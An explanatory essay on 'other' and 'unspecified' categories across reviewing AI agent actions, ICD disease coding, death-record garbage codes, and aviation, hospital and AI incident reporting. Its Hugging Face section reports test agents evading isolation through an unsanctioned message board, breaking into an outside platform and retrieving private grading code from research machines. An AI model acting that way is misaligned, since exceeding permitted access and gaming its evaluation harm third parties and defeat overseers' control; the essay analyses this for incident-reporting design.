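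Showing people fewer prompts does not always make them more careful. In Yan's user study, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were prompted about every action accepted 40% of the prompts for those seven. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories. They saw about 11 prompts on average but accepted 67% of the prompts for excessive actions. The comparison is imperfect because the second group saw prompts only where they had chosen "ask".

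In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how reviewer fatigue affects the best escalation rate. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then became less reliable with each further review. When the gate escalated all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of the 125. The result depends on the assumed decline, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. An operator would need to measure how reliable real reviewers are before choosing an escalation rate.

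*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Some of the planted errors should fit none of the labels, since a reviewer who spots an obviously dangerous command may still miss a deletion without a backup.

### What a reviewable record contains

A record of the uncopied logs would be much more useful to a reviewer if it contained:

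- the original input, including the user's request, the proposed command and any evidence about other copies
- a free-text reason, such as "no other copy exists, so copy the logs before deleting them"
- the probabilities of all the options
- the version of the list, with the definitions of its labels
- the kind of doubt that caused the escalation, such as missing facts, an unclear label, several labels that fit or none that does

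The evidence is most direct for showing reviewers the original input. Hossain and colleagues divided their volunteers among four displays. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent puts raw invoice data in a file and asks to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the reviewer can recognize the problem only by knowing the user's restriction and how the agent made the file.

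| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

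Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Linking the steps may have helped further, but with only 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Showing a reviewer the exact command may not be enough if the reviewer can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no display would have helped.

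The evidence for a free-text reason is less direct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment with 210 people. The conditions that led to the best decisions included hedged messages from an AI partner, although people found the work less smooth. People who received generic messages accepted nearly everything. If a decision model is used, the reason would have to come from another model or a person.

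The agent is a risky source for the reason given in a record, because it may justify a bad action persuasively. To avoid this problem, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier, which did worse on unauthorized actions when it could read both the explanations and the tools' outputs. That test involved a model, but a persuasive explanation could mislead a person too. A record should therefore identify who or what wrote the reason and keep the reason separate from the original input.

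The evidence on the probabilities of all the options concerns software rather than reviewers. In the arithmetic and legal tests described earlier, a low probability for "none" often contained information that the chosen label did not. Storing every probability would let an operator apply a new threshold to old cases, but those tests did not measure whether seeing the probabilities helps a person spot a case that fits none of the labels.

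Recording which version of the list the system used is only reasonable practice so far, but there are good reasons for it. Rajput and colleagues found that adding an option changes the balance between the old ones, so a probability of 0.82 may mean something different after a revision. A reviewer also needs to know whether "ask human" was available at the time. If callers write a new list for every request, the record has to include the list itself.

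The evidence on how to present different kinds of doubt to reviewers consists mainly of stated preferences. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe medicines. They preferred a summary of the competing options when a case was ambiguous, but leaned towards seeing no recommendation when the model lacked relevant knowledge. The survey did not test whether either approach led to better decisions.

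Withholding a recommendation can also cause errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians in which hiding potentially harmful predictions made automation bias less damaging overall but increased false negatives. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reports that clinicians who learn that a model has abstained miss more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. They may take the abstention as a sign that nothing is wrong. Stating the kind of doubt might prevent this, but neither source reports testing it.

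The reviewer also needs a way to give an answer that is not on the list. Amazon's agent-building service, Bedrock Agents, offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", which lets a person change the details of an action or add information before it runs.

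## "Other" and "unspecified" codes in medicine

Doctors and statistical offices were dealing with cases that fit no listed label long before AI developers were. Their most widely used list is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO). It began about 150 years ago as a list of causes of death and now also covers illnesses, injuries and reasons for seeking care. The current revision is ICD-11, but the death statistics below mostly use ICD-10 codes.

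WHO's reference guide defines a classification as an exhaustive set of mutually exclusive categories, the same two properties assumed in a choice question. Statistics depend on both, because a death that fitted two categories would be counted twice and one that fitted none would be left out of the total.

A list with a separate category for every condition would be too long to use. WHO decides which conditions get their own category by considering how often they appear in records, the medical evidence for them, how much detail is useful, and whether earlier revisions already counted them separately. It also tries to limit the number of categories that countries must report. Everything else goes into residual categories, so that every case has a place. WHO contrasts this with a medical terminology, a collection of defined terms that can't be used to report something until someone adds a term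 for it.

### Unlisted conditions and incomplete records

ICD-11 has two kinds of residual code. Coders use "other specified" when the record describes a condition precisely but the list has no category for it. They use "unspecified" when the record does not contain enough information to choose a category.

*Epidemiology of eating disorders* (2023), a review of Australian and international research, gives codes for eating disorders. Anorexia nervosa is 6B80, bulimia nervosa is 6B81 and binge eating disorder is 6B82, while 6B8Y is for other specified disorders and 6B8Z for unspecified ones. If a doctor finds that a patient regularly vomits to control their weight but never binges, the coder uses 6B8Y, because the condition is known but has no code of its own. If the notes contain only the words "eating disorder", the coder uses 6B8Z.

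In most of ICD-11, a final Y means "other specified" and a final Z means "unspecified" (a few crowded chapters also use F and G), so a program can count both kinds of residual case without reading the code titles. Some groups need only one of these codes. If a condition must be either congenital or acquired, ICD-11 has no "other" code because there is no third possibility. It still has an "unspecified" code because the record may not show which applies.

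When a condition isn't listed, coders find the closest match on the list and use the residual code there, rather than one "other" code for all unlisted conditions. The code 6B8Y, for example, still identifies the case as an eating disorder.

Without an "unspecified" code, a classification may require coders to assume a detail missing from the record. Before the ICD's eighth revision, coders had to classify an aortic aneurysm of unstated cause as syphilitic, so readers of the totals would have seen a definite cause that no doctor had given. ICD-11 puts most such cases in an unspecified category.

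ICD-11 also lets coders combine codes into a cluster, which reduces the need for new categories. They write a duodenal ulcer with acute bleeding as DA63.Z/ME24.90, with the first code for the ulcer and the second for the bleeding. Extension codes can add details such as severity, the part of the body or how certain the diagnosis is. Each condition in WHO's underlying database also has a permanent identifier, so software can record exactly which condition a patient had even if the statistics count it under "other".

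### When most patients are "not otherwise specified"

A residual category can become the most common label. This happened with eating disorders under DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. Patients who did not meet the full criteria for anorexia or bulimia received the diagnosis "eating disorder not otherwise specified" (EDNOS). According to *Clinical characteristics and distinctiveness of DSM-5 eating disorder diagnoses*, this group may have included 50% to 70% of patients in outpatient and specialist care, yet researchers rarely studied it.

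*An update on the prevalence of eating disorders in the general population* cites evidence that eating disorder not otherwise specified (EDNOS) does at least as much physical and psychological damage as anorexia or bulimia. The label covered very different patients, including people with binge eating disorder and people who met every criterion for anorexia except one.

The fifth edition, DSM-5, appeared in 2013. It loosened the criteria for anorexia and bulimia, made binge eating disorder a diagnosis of its own, and divided the residual category into "other specified" and "unspecified". Caudle, Pang and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective study of the impact of DSM-5 on the diagnosis*, of eating disorders, measured the effect by applying both sets of criteria to the records of the same 285 patients at a clinic in Melbourne:

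| Diagnosis | DSM-IV | DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anorexia nervosa | 130 (45.6%) | 195 (68.4%) |
| Bulimia nervosa | 56 (19.6%) | 58 (20.4%) |
| Residual categories | 99 (34.7%) | 32 (11.2%) |

Of the 65 patients who moved from the residual category to anorexia, 49 had not met the DSM-IV requirement that women miss at least three periods in a row. DSM-5 dropped that requirement. Other patients moved because DSM-5 no longer gives a specific weight limit, or because it accepts behaviour that prevents weight gain in place of a stated fear of gaining weight.

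The exact size of the fall depends on how the researchers read the new criteria. They counted some people of normal weight as having anorexia if they had lost weight rapidly or had once been much heavier. They acknowledge that another clinician might call these cases "atypical anorexia", which belongs under "other specified". A single researcher reviewed all the files. The clinic had no patients with binge eating disorder, so the new category for it did not affect the result. Caudle and colleagues cite reductions of 17.0% to 22.1% in clinical samples from the United States, Portugal, Sweden and Japan, which suggests that the fall was not limited to one clinic.

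The residual share did not fall in every study. In *Do DSM-5 Eating Disorder Criteria Overpathologize Normative Eating Patterns*, a study of people with obesity, 18% had a residual diagnosis under DSM-IV and 21% under DSM-5. The study counted binge eating disorder separately under both sets of criteria, so making it an official diagnosis could not reduce the residual share.

Shrinking the residual category does not necessarily improve the classification. In Melbourne, nearly all of the reduction came from widening an existing category, and the study could not test whether clinicians would apply the wider category consistently. The cases left in the residual category are still very mixed. *Feeding and eating disorders in the DSM-5 era* (2017) notes that they include purging disorder, which can cause serious medical complications.

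### Deaths with unusable causes

The harm from vague codes is easiest to measure in death records. In international statistics, each death has one underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it. If a child with pneumonia develops sepsis and dies, the underlying cause is pneumonia. If the certificate gives sepsis as the underlying cause, the pneumonia is missing from the statistics.

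Researchers call codes that can't serve as an underlying cause of death "garbage codes". The term dates from 1996, and *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (2010) acknowledges that some practitioners find it pejorative. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (Johnson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates causes of death worldwide, handles these codes. Some are vague, such as cancer of an unknown site. Others are symptoms, such as back pain, or later steps in the chain of events leading to death, such as heart failure.

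Garbage codes therefore overlap with residual codes but are not the same. Sepsis has its own valid code, but that code does not identify the condition that started the chain of events leading to death. Organizations also differ on which codes they count as garbage. The Global Burden of Disease study includes accidental drug poisoning among its garbage codes, but WHO does not list it as an ill-defined cause.

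Johnson and colleagues' figures imply that about 29% of the registered deaths in their database from 1980 to 2019 had a garbage code. "Major" garbage codes, which at best narrow the cause to one broad group such as injuries, made up 16.9% of all registered deaths. Around 2015, the share of major codes ranged from 3.7% to 67.3% across the places studied. Even in Sweden, a wealthy country with universal health care, 25.5% of deaths in 2023 had garbage codes, according to Gray, Allebeck and colleagues (2026) in *Regional and educational disparities in inaccurately coded deaths in Sweden, 1997–2023*.

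To make the figures comparable, analysts redistribute these deaths among plausible causes. The Global Burden of Disease study does this separately by age, sex, place and year. For sepsis and similar codes, it uses death certificates that list the whole chain of events. Let D_c be the estimated number of deaths from an underlying cause c, and f_c the share of those deaths that involve sepsis. The share of sepsis-coded deaths that goes to cause c is

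f_c × D_c / (the sum of f × D over all possible causes).

For example, suppose there are only two possible causes. The first kills 1,000 people and 20% of those deaths involve sepsis, while the second kills 4,000 and 5% involve sepsis. Each accounts for 200 deaths with sepsis, so each receives half of the deaths that doctors coded only as sepsis.

This method doesn't work for a code such as "unspecified stroke", because a doctor who writes that will not also name the type of stroke on the certificate. For these codes, researchers look at which specific causes become more common as the vague code becomes rarer. *Method for redistributing ill-defined causes of death* (Grigoriev, Bonnet and Perdrix, 2024) refines a related approach from the 1950s that relies on differences between regions of one country.

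The most common method, used for 39.6% of the garbage-coded deaths, simply divides them among causes in proportion to the deaths that already have a usable code. This assumes that doctors are equally likely to miscode every cause. Suppose 600 people die of cause A and 400 of cause B, and doctors give a garbage code to 10% of the first group and 40% of the second. The records then show 540 deaths from A, 240 from B and 220 with a garbage code. Proportional redistribution produces 692 deaths from A and 308 from B. The total is right, but A's share is still 69%, as it was among the usable records, when it should be 60%. Constrained decoding has the same weakness when it scales up the probabilities of the listed answers.

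Redistribution can change a country's apparent health problems considerably. Johnson and colleagues give the ranking of causes in 2015 before and after correction:

| Country | Cause of death | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Ischaemic stroke | 31 | 2 |
| United States | Ischaemic stroke | 28 | 5 |
| United States | Opioid use disorders | 141 | 16 |
| France | Ischaemic stroke | 9 | 4 |
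| Japan | Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 9 | 1 |

These rankings also reflect separate corrections for misdiagnosed conditions, including dementia, so redistribution does not explain every change. The corrected figures are also estimates, and no method of this kind can establish what killed a particular person. The sepsis method takes its death counts from the study's earlier results, so an overestimate in one edition can carry over into the next.

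### Getting a better code at the start

It is better to record a usable cause in the first place. Norway gradually replaced paper death certificates with electronic ones from 2018. A doctor enters a diagnosis or code, and the software suggests matching causes in a drop-down menu. If none fits, the doctor can write in a free-text field, and trained coders classify the entry. Since 2020 the software has also prompted doctors for a more specific cause if they enter only an ill-defined one.

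Forthun, Ellingsen and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of transition from paper to electronic death records*, compared paper and electronic death certificates across 248,225 deaths. Garbage codes appeared on 25.6% of the paper certificates and 20.1% of the electronic ones. After adjustment for age, sex and place of death, the risk of a garbage code was 21% lower on electronic certificates. The software may not explain the whole difference, because the change came with extra training and overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the first doctors to switch were probably the most motivated.

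Most of the improvement came from adding detail to causes that were already nearly specific enough. Between 2018 and 2023, minor garbage codes fell from 11.4% to 7.8% of all deaths, while major ones fell only from 14.2% to 13.7%. Forthun and colleagues warn that a more specific code is not necessarily more correct, and that a menu can introduce systematic errors. For example, a doctor may pick a cause because the menu suggests it.

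Use of a residual code can rise as records improve. In Norway, the code for an unknown cause of death became more common as fewer deaths lacked a certificate or a cause altogether. Some deaths once missing from the statistics may now be counted under unknown cause.

Only about 10% of deaths in Finland have garbage codes. Medical examiners there review every death certificate and return uninformative ones to the doctor with written instructions, and doctors can phone for advice. Finland also carries out more forensic autopsies when the cause is unclear, so the review is probably not the only reason for its low rate. Gray and colleagues add that some causes are impossible to determine, for example because the body has decomposed, and that nobody should press doctors to invent one.

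### A code for a new disease

At the start of 2020 the ICD had no code for COVID-19. In February the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told hospitals to code a confirmed case with pneumonia as "other viral pneumonia" (J12.89) and to add "other coronavirus" as the cause (B97.29). Together these residual codes described the illness fairly well, but they also fit pneumonia caused by a coronavirus already in circulation.

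ICD-10 contains a block of unused codes that WHO can assign in an emergency. In 2019 WHO assigned one of them, U07.0, to lung injuries related to vaping. Before that code was available, American hospitals coded these cases by the type of lung damage, so no single code identified the outbreak. Early in 2020 WHO assigned U07.1 to COVID-19, and American hospitals began to use it on April 1. WHO later added U07.2 for patients diagnosed without laboratory confirmation, which separated them from confirmed cases while still recording their disease as COVID-19.

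COVID-19 had its own code, so it could appear in routine statistics alongside other diseases. Gray and colleagues' tables for Sweden include about 19,900 deaths from it up to 2023, roughly 8,700 of them among people with the lowest level of education. Redistributing deaths recorded under vague codes raises the total to about 23,800, so some COVID-19 deaths seem to have been given vague codes even though the disease was well known and had its own.

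A new code does not change old records. A hospital that wants to count its earliest COVID-19 patients has to check test results or doctors' notes, because the code "other coronavirus" alone doesn't distinguish them from other patients who received it.

### Who ends up under "other"

The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined the ICD at length in *Sorting Things Out* (1999) and argued that every system of categories favours some points of view and silences others. On this account, residual categories affect who is visible in the statistics as well as how accurate the totals are. People whose condition has its own category can be counted and studied, and officials can plan services for them, while people coded as "other" appear only as a mixed group about which little can be known.

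Patients with EDNOS, for example, were numerous and seriously ill but attracted little research. Vague codes can also be more common in some social groups than in others, as Gray and colleagues' Swedish data show. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of a garbage code were 12.8% higher for people with the lowest level of education than for those with the highest. Redistribution more than tripled the count of diabetes deaths in the least educated group, from 8,480 to 27,000 over the whole period, and raised it from 862 to 2,250 in the most educated group. A health service that used the raw figures would underestimate diabetes in both groups, but more so in the least educated.

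The Swedish result supports only part of Bowker and Star's argument. The ICD has codes for diabetes, so these deaths mostly show a failure to establish or record the cause, rather than a list that lacks a category for poorer people. Gray and colleagues suggest that less educated patients may have more illnesses at once or communicate less well with doctors, but they did not test these explanations. Their redistribution method also ignored education, so it could not correct for the error if doctors miscode different diseases in each education group.

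A practical reply to Bowker and Star is that no usable list can be complete. Each new category makes a list harder to learn and leaves fewer cases in each category, and new diseases will keep appearing. This is a good reason to have an "other" category, but not to leave any particular group in it. At some clinics, half or more of the patients had eating disorder not otherwise specified (EDNOS), which is hard to justify by the need for a short list.

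### Residual codes for AI decisions

The difference between "other specified" and "unspecified" also applies to a gate for an AI agent. The uncopied logs would be "other specified", and a deletion whose input does not mention the backup would be "unspecified". With two labels instead of a single "ask human" label, an operator could count each kind of case. But models may not use the two labels correctly, since Jev and GPT-6 Sol rarely chose "I don't know" when they should have in the medical exam test.

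Combined codes could also improve a gate. It could return "allow" with a condition such as "after making a copy", just as a coder records an ulcer with bleeding. Someone would still have to write the list of conditions in advance, along with the software that carries out each one.

Spare codes are harder to transfer to a decision model, because an extra option on its list can shift the probabilities of the others, while an empty code in a medical database does no harm. They would be safer on the form that reviewers fill in afterwards, where reviewers could use them to mark a new kind of case before anyone changes the gate.

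Medical coding also leaves more room to resolve unclear cases than an AI gate does. Trained coders usually work after the event from a written record, and they can ask for more information. Norway's registry did so for 2.9% of deaths. A gate returns a label in a fraction of a second and software acts on it at once, so "other" is not a safe answer in itself, as the Tempe crash showed.

Hospitals also keep case notes, so a coder can later give a case marked "other" a better code, or code the same cases under two versions of a list. If an AI system stores only the label and its probability, no one can recode its cases later. Analysts can correct a national total by redistributing badly coded deaths, but a statistical correction can't restore files that were deleted because 30 of last week's "allow" decisions were wrong.

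## Category lists in accident and AI incident reporting

An incident report usually combines codes from fixed lists with a written account of the event. Analysts use the codes to count events, and they can return to the account years later to answer questions that no code covered at the time. Aviation has collected reports this way for about fifty years and hospitals for decades. The organizations that track AI incidents are now choosing their own lists.

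### Written accounts in aviation

In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later, but the airline discussed it only inside the company. In 1976, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that such warnings would reach everyone. The FAA funds the system and NASA runs it.

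NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others voluntarily send reports in their own words. To encourage reporting, the FAA waives penalties for most accidental rule violations if the person reports within 10 days. Two analysts, drawn from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, read each report within five working days and assign it a broad category. If a report deserves closer study, an analyst adds detailed codes and may phone the reporter. NASA removes identifying details and destroys the original, but keeps the reporter's account in a public database beside the codes.

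The person who saw the event never has to find the right code. An analyst who has seen thousands of other reports chooses it. NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. If two analysts read each report, at five minutes per reading, the work would take about 17,700 hours a year.

The accounts proved useful in 2022, when American phone companies began switching on 5G networks whose frequencies could disturb radar altimeters, the instruments that measure an aircraft's height above the ground. A copy of NASA's 15-page *ASRS Coding Taxonomy* archived in 2020 has no code for this hazard. An analyst could mark an equipment problem as "critical" or "less severe", or add a note under "other", but a count of equipment problems would have mixed these reports with reports of every other kind of fault.

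Searching the accounts worked better. The aviation magazine AIN searched the 2022 accounts for "5G" and found 143 reports (*NASA Reports Show Possible 5G Interference Issues*, 2023). In one, the autopilot pushed the nose down hard less than 100 feet above the ground at Los Angeles. Business Insider reported that the database held 93 reports of faulty or failing radar altimeters from January to May 2022, although a normal year might bring only a handful.

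The search also returned reports that were not about interference. A few pilots had used "5G" to describe turbulence, and many complained that the FAA's warnings had made some approaches unavailable. Even the relevant reports could not establish the cause. Many of the pilots also mentioned GPS interference, which military jamming tests might explain, and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the reports. Removing identifying details had removed much of the information about aircraft and equipment types, so the reports could not show which products were failing.

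A text search can miss reports too. NASA's *Search Strategies* advises users looking for takeoffs to search for "tkof", "take off" and "take-off" as well, because the software finds only what the user types. A broader search for every word containing "air" also returns "repaired" and "fair". AIN's count of 143 would leave out a pilot who described a wildly wrong altimeter without writing "5G", and anyone whose report NASA had not selected for the public database.

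### "Other" and "unknown" occurrences

A joint team from the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team maintains a shorter list for accidents and incidents worldwide. CAST/ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) has 36 categories, such as bird strikes and runway excursions. Two are residual. OTHR is for any occurrence that no other category covers, and UNK is for occurrences with too little information to classify, including missing aircraft. UNK can be temporary, since it also covers cases where investigators expect to learn more. The ICD's "other specified" and "unspecified" codes divide cases in the same way.

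Several fields in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) list have a single code for "Other / Unknown", so readers can't tell from a count of that code whether the list lacked a category or the analyst lacked information.

Coders may assign several categories to one occurrence. If an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, they record both categories. Like the response sets described earlier, this helps when several labels fit but not when none does.

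When a list changes, old records may need new labels. Bird strikes counted as "other" until the team added a category for them in 2008, and CAST/ICAO suggest that users replace "other" with "BIRD" in older records where a bird was involved. As with the earliest COVID-19 cases, this works only if the original records contain the necessary detail. Changing a list can also distort trends. A passenger's heart attack counted as a cabin safety event until October 2013 and has counted as a medical event since then, so a chart of cabin events that spans that date will show a fall even if nothing changed on board.

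### Hospital reports filed as "miscellaneous"

In most hospitals, the nurse or doctor who reports a safety problem also picks its category, sometimes from more than 20. The category definitions can be hard to find, and people in different professions classify the same event differently. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found about 25% of reports end up under vague labels such as "miscellaneous" or "other". England's national system received about 2.3 million reports in the year to March 2022. If the same share applied there, about 575,000 of them would need further review.

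A label can be vague without being called "miscellaneous". Press Ganey, a company that analyses health care data, reports that "other care management" accounts for over 27% of the incidents it receives, and that staff often use it as a catchall.

A large residual category might mean that the list is missing something, or that busy people don't look for the right label. The little evidence available points mostly to the second explanation. MedStar Health, an American hospital group, trained software on more than 60,000 reports to move "miscellaneous" ones into more specific categories. Its *Patient Safety Event Report Algorithms* gives an accuracy of 92%, and the nine staff who tried the software agreed that many of the reports could be reclassified. MedStar published these figures while looking for a business partner, and it does not give the share of reports that still fitted no category,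 which would be the best clue that the list is missing one.

Software that classifies incident reports is confined to a fixed list, like the gates described earlier. Chen and colleagues used 861 reports from maternity units, which staff had sorted into 25 types. They trained and tested their classifiers only on the seven most common types, which covered 73% of the reports. The best classifier chose the right type for 75.4% of the test reports, and the right type was among its top two for 84.9%. It did very well on reports about laboratory tests but poorly on reports about errors of assessment and diagnosis, which it often filed under care coordination.

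Language models do better on simple questions. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on 200 reports from a Swedish region. Its answers matched those of two pharmacists on whether a report concerned medication in 96.0% of cases, and on the type of medication error in 76.5%. The model was already old when the study appeared, so current models may do better.

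The researchers first showed the model examples from the region's records, which more than 500 people had coded. The coding was so inconsistent that the model matched it only about half the time. Written rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final version also included the pharmacists' informal rules of thumb and a second prompt for criticising each answer. Many of the codes in such a database are evidently too unreliable for a model to learn from, but the pharmacists were able to recode the reports from the written accounts.

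Staff can also miscode harmful incidents as harmless. *Revealing the hidden harms in end-of-life care* examined 388 reports about injected medicines that staff had coded as causing no harm. In 107 of them (28%), the written account described physical or psychological harm. Some reporters had a narrower idea of harm than the researchers, and others had explained the error away afterwards. The accounts were often short, so the researchers may have missed further cases.

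### A code for missing terms

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum maintains a shared list of medical device problems, which corresponds to the codes of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes the list as having 27 top-level categories, A01 to A27, one of which, A11, is for software. Reporters should use A27, "Appropriate Term/Code Not Available", only as a last resort, and should state the term they would have preferred so that the list's editors can consider adding it. A separate code, A26, is for insufficient information.

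This design works well for problems that somebody notices and reports. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the typical failures of AI devices are never reported. Suppose a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because an 80% chance always allows for a healthy patient. Nobody has an event to report, so the failure never gets a code.

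Other failures also can't be detected from a single patient's case. A device may become less accurate when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data, or it may give different results to two patients who are medically alike. Detecting the first problem requires comparing many patients, and detecting the second requires comparing at least two. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on changes in how customers use the device.

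The supporting evidence is 943 reports on AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. The reporting form sorts events into malfunctions (857), injuries (84) and deaths (2). The written accounts of both deaths indicated that the device was not responsible. One "injury" involved a false-negative heart scan, which the manufacturer attributed to an analyst's mistake, not the software. The "malfunctions" ranged from a user's expired test strip to a monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts.

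Many reports also lacked basic facts. For example, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. However, two kinds of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the 943 reports, so the difference may reflect the habits of two manufacturers more than anything about AI. The calibration example doesn't depend on these figures and is the stronger part of the argument.

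In 2025, Babic and colleagues considered it infeasible to analyse the written accounts on a large scale. The Swedish results suggest that scale is no longer much of an obstacle, although a language model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down.

### Three approaches to AI incidents

AI incident reporting is much newer, and its designers have looked to older industries for advice. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems from those industries and identifies seven choices a designer must make, including who reports and to whom, whether reporters can stay anonymous, which types of incident count, and whether near misses qualify.

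The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI, mostly drawn from the news. It keeps the reports themselves and applies several taxonomies to them:

- One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University records what kind of harm occurred and who suffered it.
- The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy records what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. Coders can mark each answer as known or only potential.
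- One from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Each of these questions also has an "other" option. The taxonomy then assigns the incident to a domain of risk.

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common template, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. It is meant to let countries report incidents in the same way while responding under their own laws. The OECD began with 88 possible criteria and cut them to 29, of which seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident. According to a law firm's summary, Burges Salmon's *OECD publishes paper on AI incident reporting*, the template also has fields for the system's level of autonomy, interactions between several models, and further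 details. Developers can add what they did to stop the harm or prevent it from happening again.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This creates only two labels, because an event either meets the definition or does not. The definition helps determine what a company must report, whereas the other two schemes are used to describe events that someone has already decided to record.

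### Coding the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI also disclosed that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's own research computers and retrieve private grading code (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, November 2026).

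The table below applies each scheme to these facts. It is an illustrative exercise, and none of the organizations has endorsed these answers.

| Scheme | What its fields could record | What they would leave open or omit |
|---|---|---|
| CSET taxonomy | Harm to a company, Hugging Face | How the agents came to attack it |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Language-model agents taking a cybersecurity test | Whether the main failure was in the agents, their isolation or the design of the test |
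| MIT taxonomy | Caused by AI, before deployment | Whether it was intentional |
| OECD framework | High autonomy, possibly an interaction of several models, and OpenAI's response | The message board and the number of agents, except in the written description |
| EU definition | A serious incident or not | Everything else |

The question about intent shows how a short list can fail on a new kind of event. The agents pursued the break-in as a means to an end, which fits "intentional", but OpenAI did not want it to happen, which fits "unintentional". Choosing "other" would hide the most unusual feature of the case. It is also unclear how to fill in the OECD's field for several models, because hundreds of agents can be copies of one model.

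The EU's definition may not cover the break-in. Nobody died, and Hugging Face probably doesn't count as critical infrastructure. Coverage would depend on whether the agents exposed personal data or seriously damaged property. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) that some lawyers also think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering the break-in, since it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model.

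If an archive kept only the codes, the entry would show that a highly autonomous AI system harmed a company during testing. An incident in which a single agent attacked the wrong server because of a typo in its instructions could have an identical entry. The two events need different remedies, since checking the target address would prevent the second but wouldn't affect a message board that connects 1,200 agents. The connection with July 19 would also be lost, and the codes don't determine whether the two intrusions are one incident or two.

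An editor could now add a code for unsanctioned communication between agents. MIT's taxonomy already has a category for risks from interacting AI systems, so experts had foreseen part of this. But a coder who can choose only one category would have to weigh that one against others, such as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. A researcher who wants to find earlier cases of agents messaging each other will need the written accounts, as AIN did with 5G.

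### What each part of the record is good for

Codes are better than written accounts for comparing incidents. Health care facilities in Pennsylvania submitted 326,672 safety reports in 2025, too many to compare by reading them all (Kepner and Jones, 2026, *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*). Because the reports have codes, the state can see that total reports rose by 3.6% while those involving serious harm fell by 5.8%, and that errors in procedures, treatments and tests made up 32.1% of the total. But Kepner and Jones warn that yearly changes may come from differences in reporting, so a common list of codes doesn't make the numbers fully comparable.

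Written accounts are better than category codes for discovering new problems, and for correcting the codes themselves. They also take more work to read and are harder to share. NASA protects reporters by deleting details that would have helped engineers, and AI companies will probably want to withhold details of security flaws. Language models have reduced the work of reading by making it easy to put a new question to old accounts. A search by meaning could find a pilot's report of a faulty altimeter even if the report doesn't contain the term "5G". The search results would still need to be checked against human judgment.

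Incident reports work best when they combine a mandatory account of the incident with a fairly short category list that has separate codes for "no suitable term" and "not enough information". The first code should have a space for the missing term. The OECD's template has the mandatory account, and the device regulators have the two codes.

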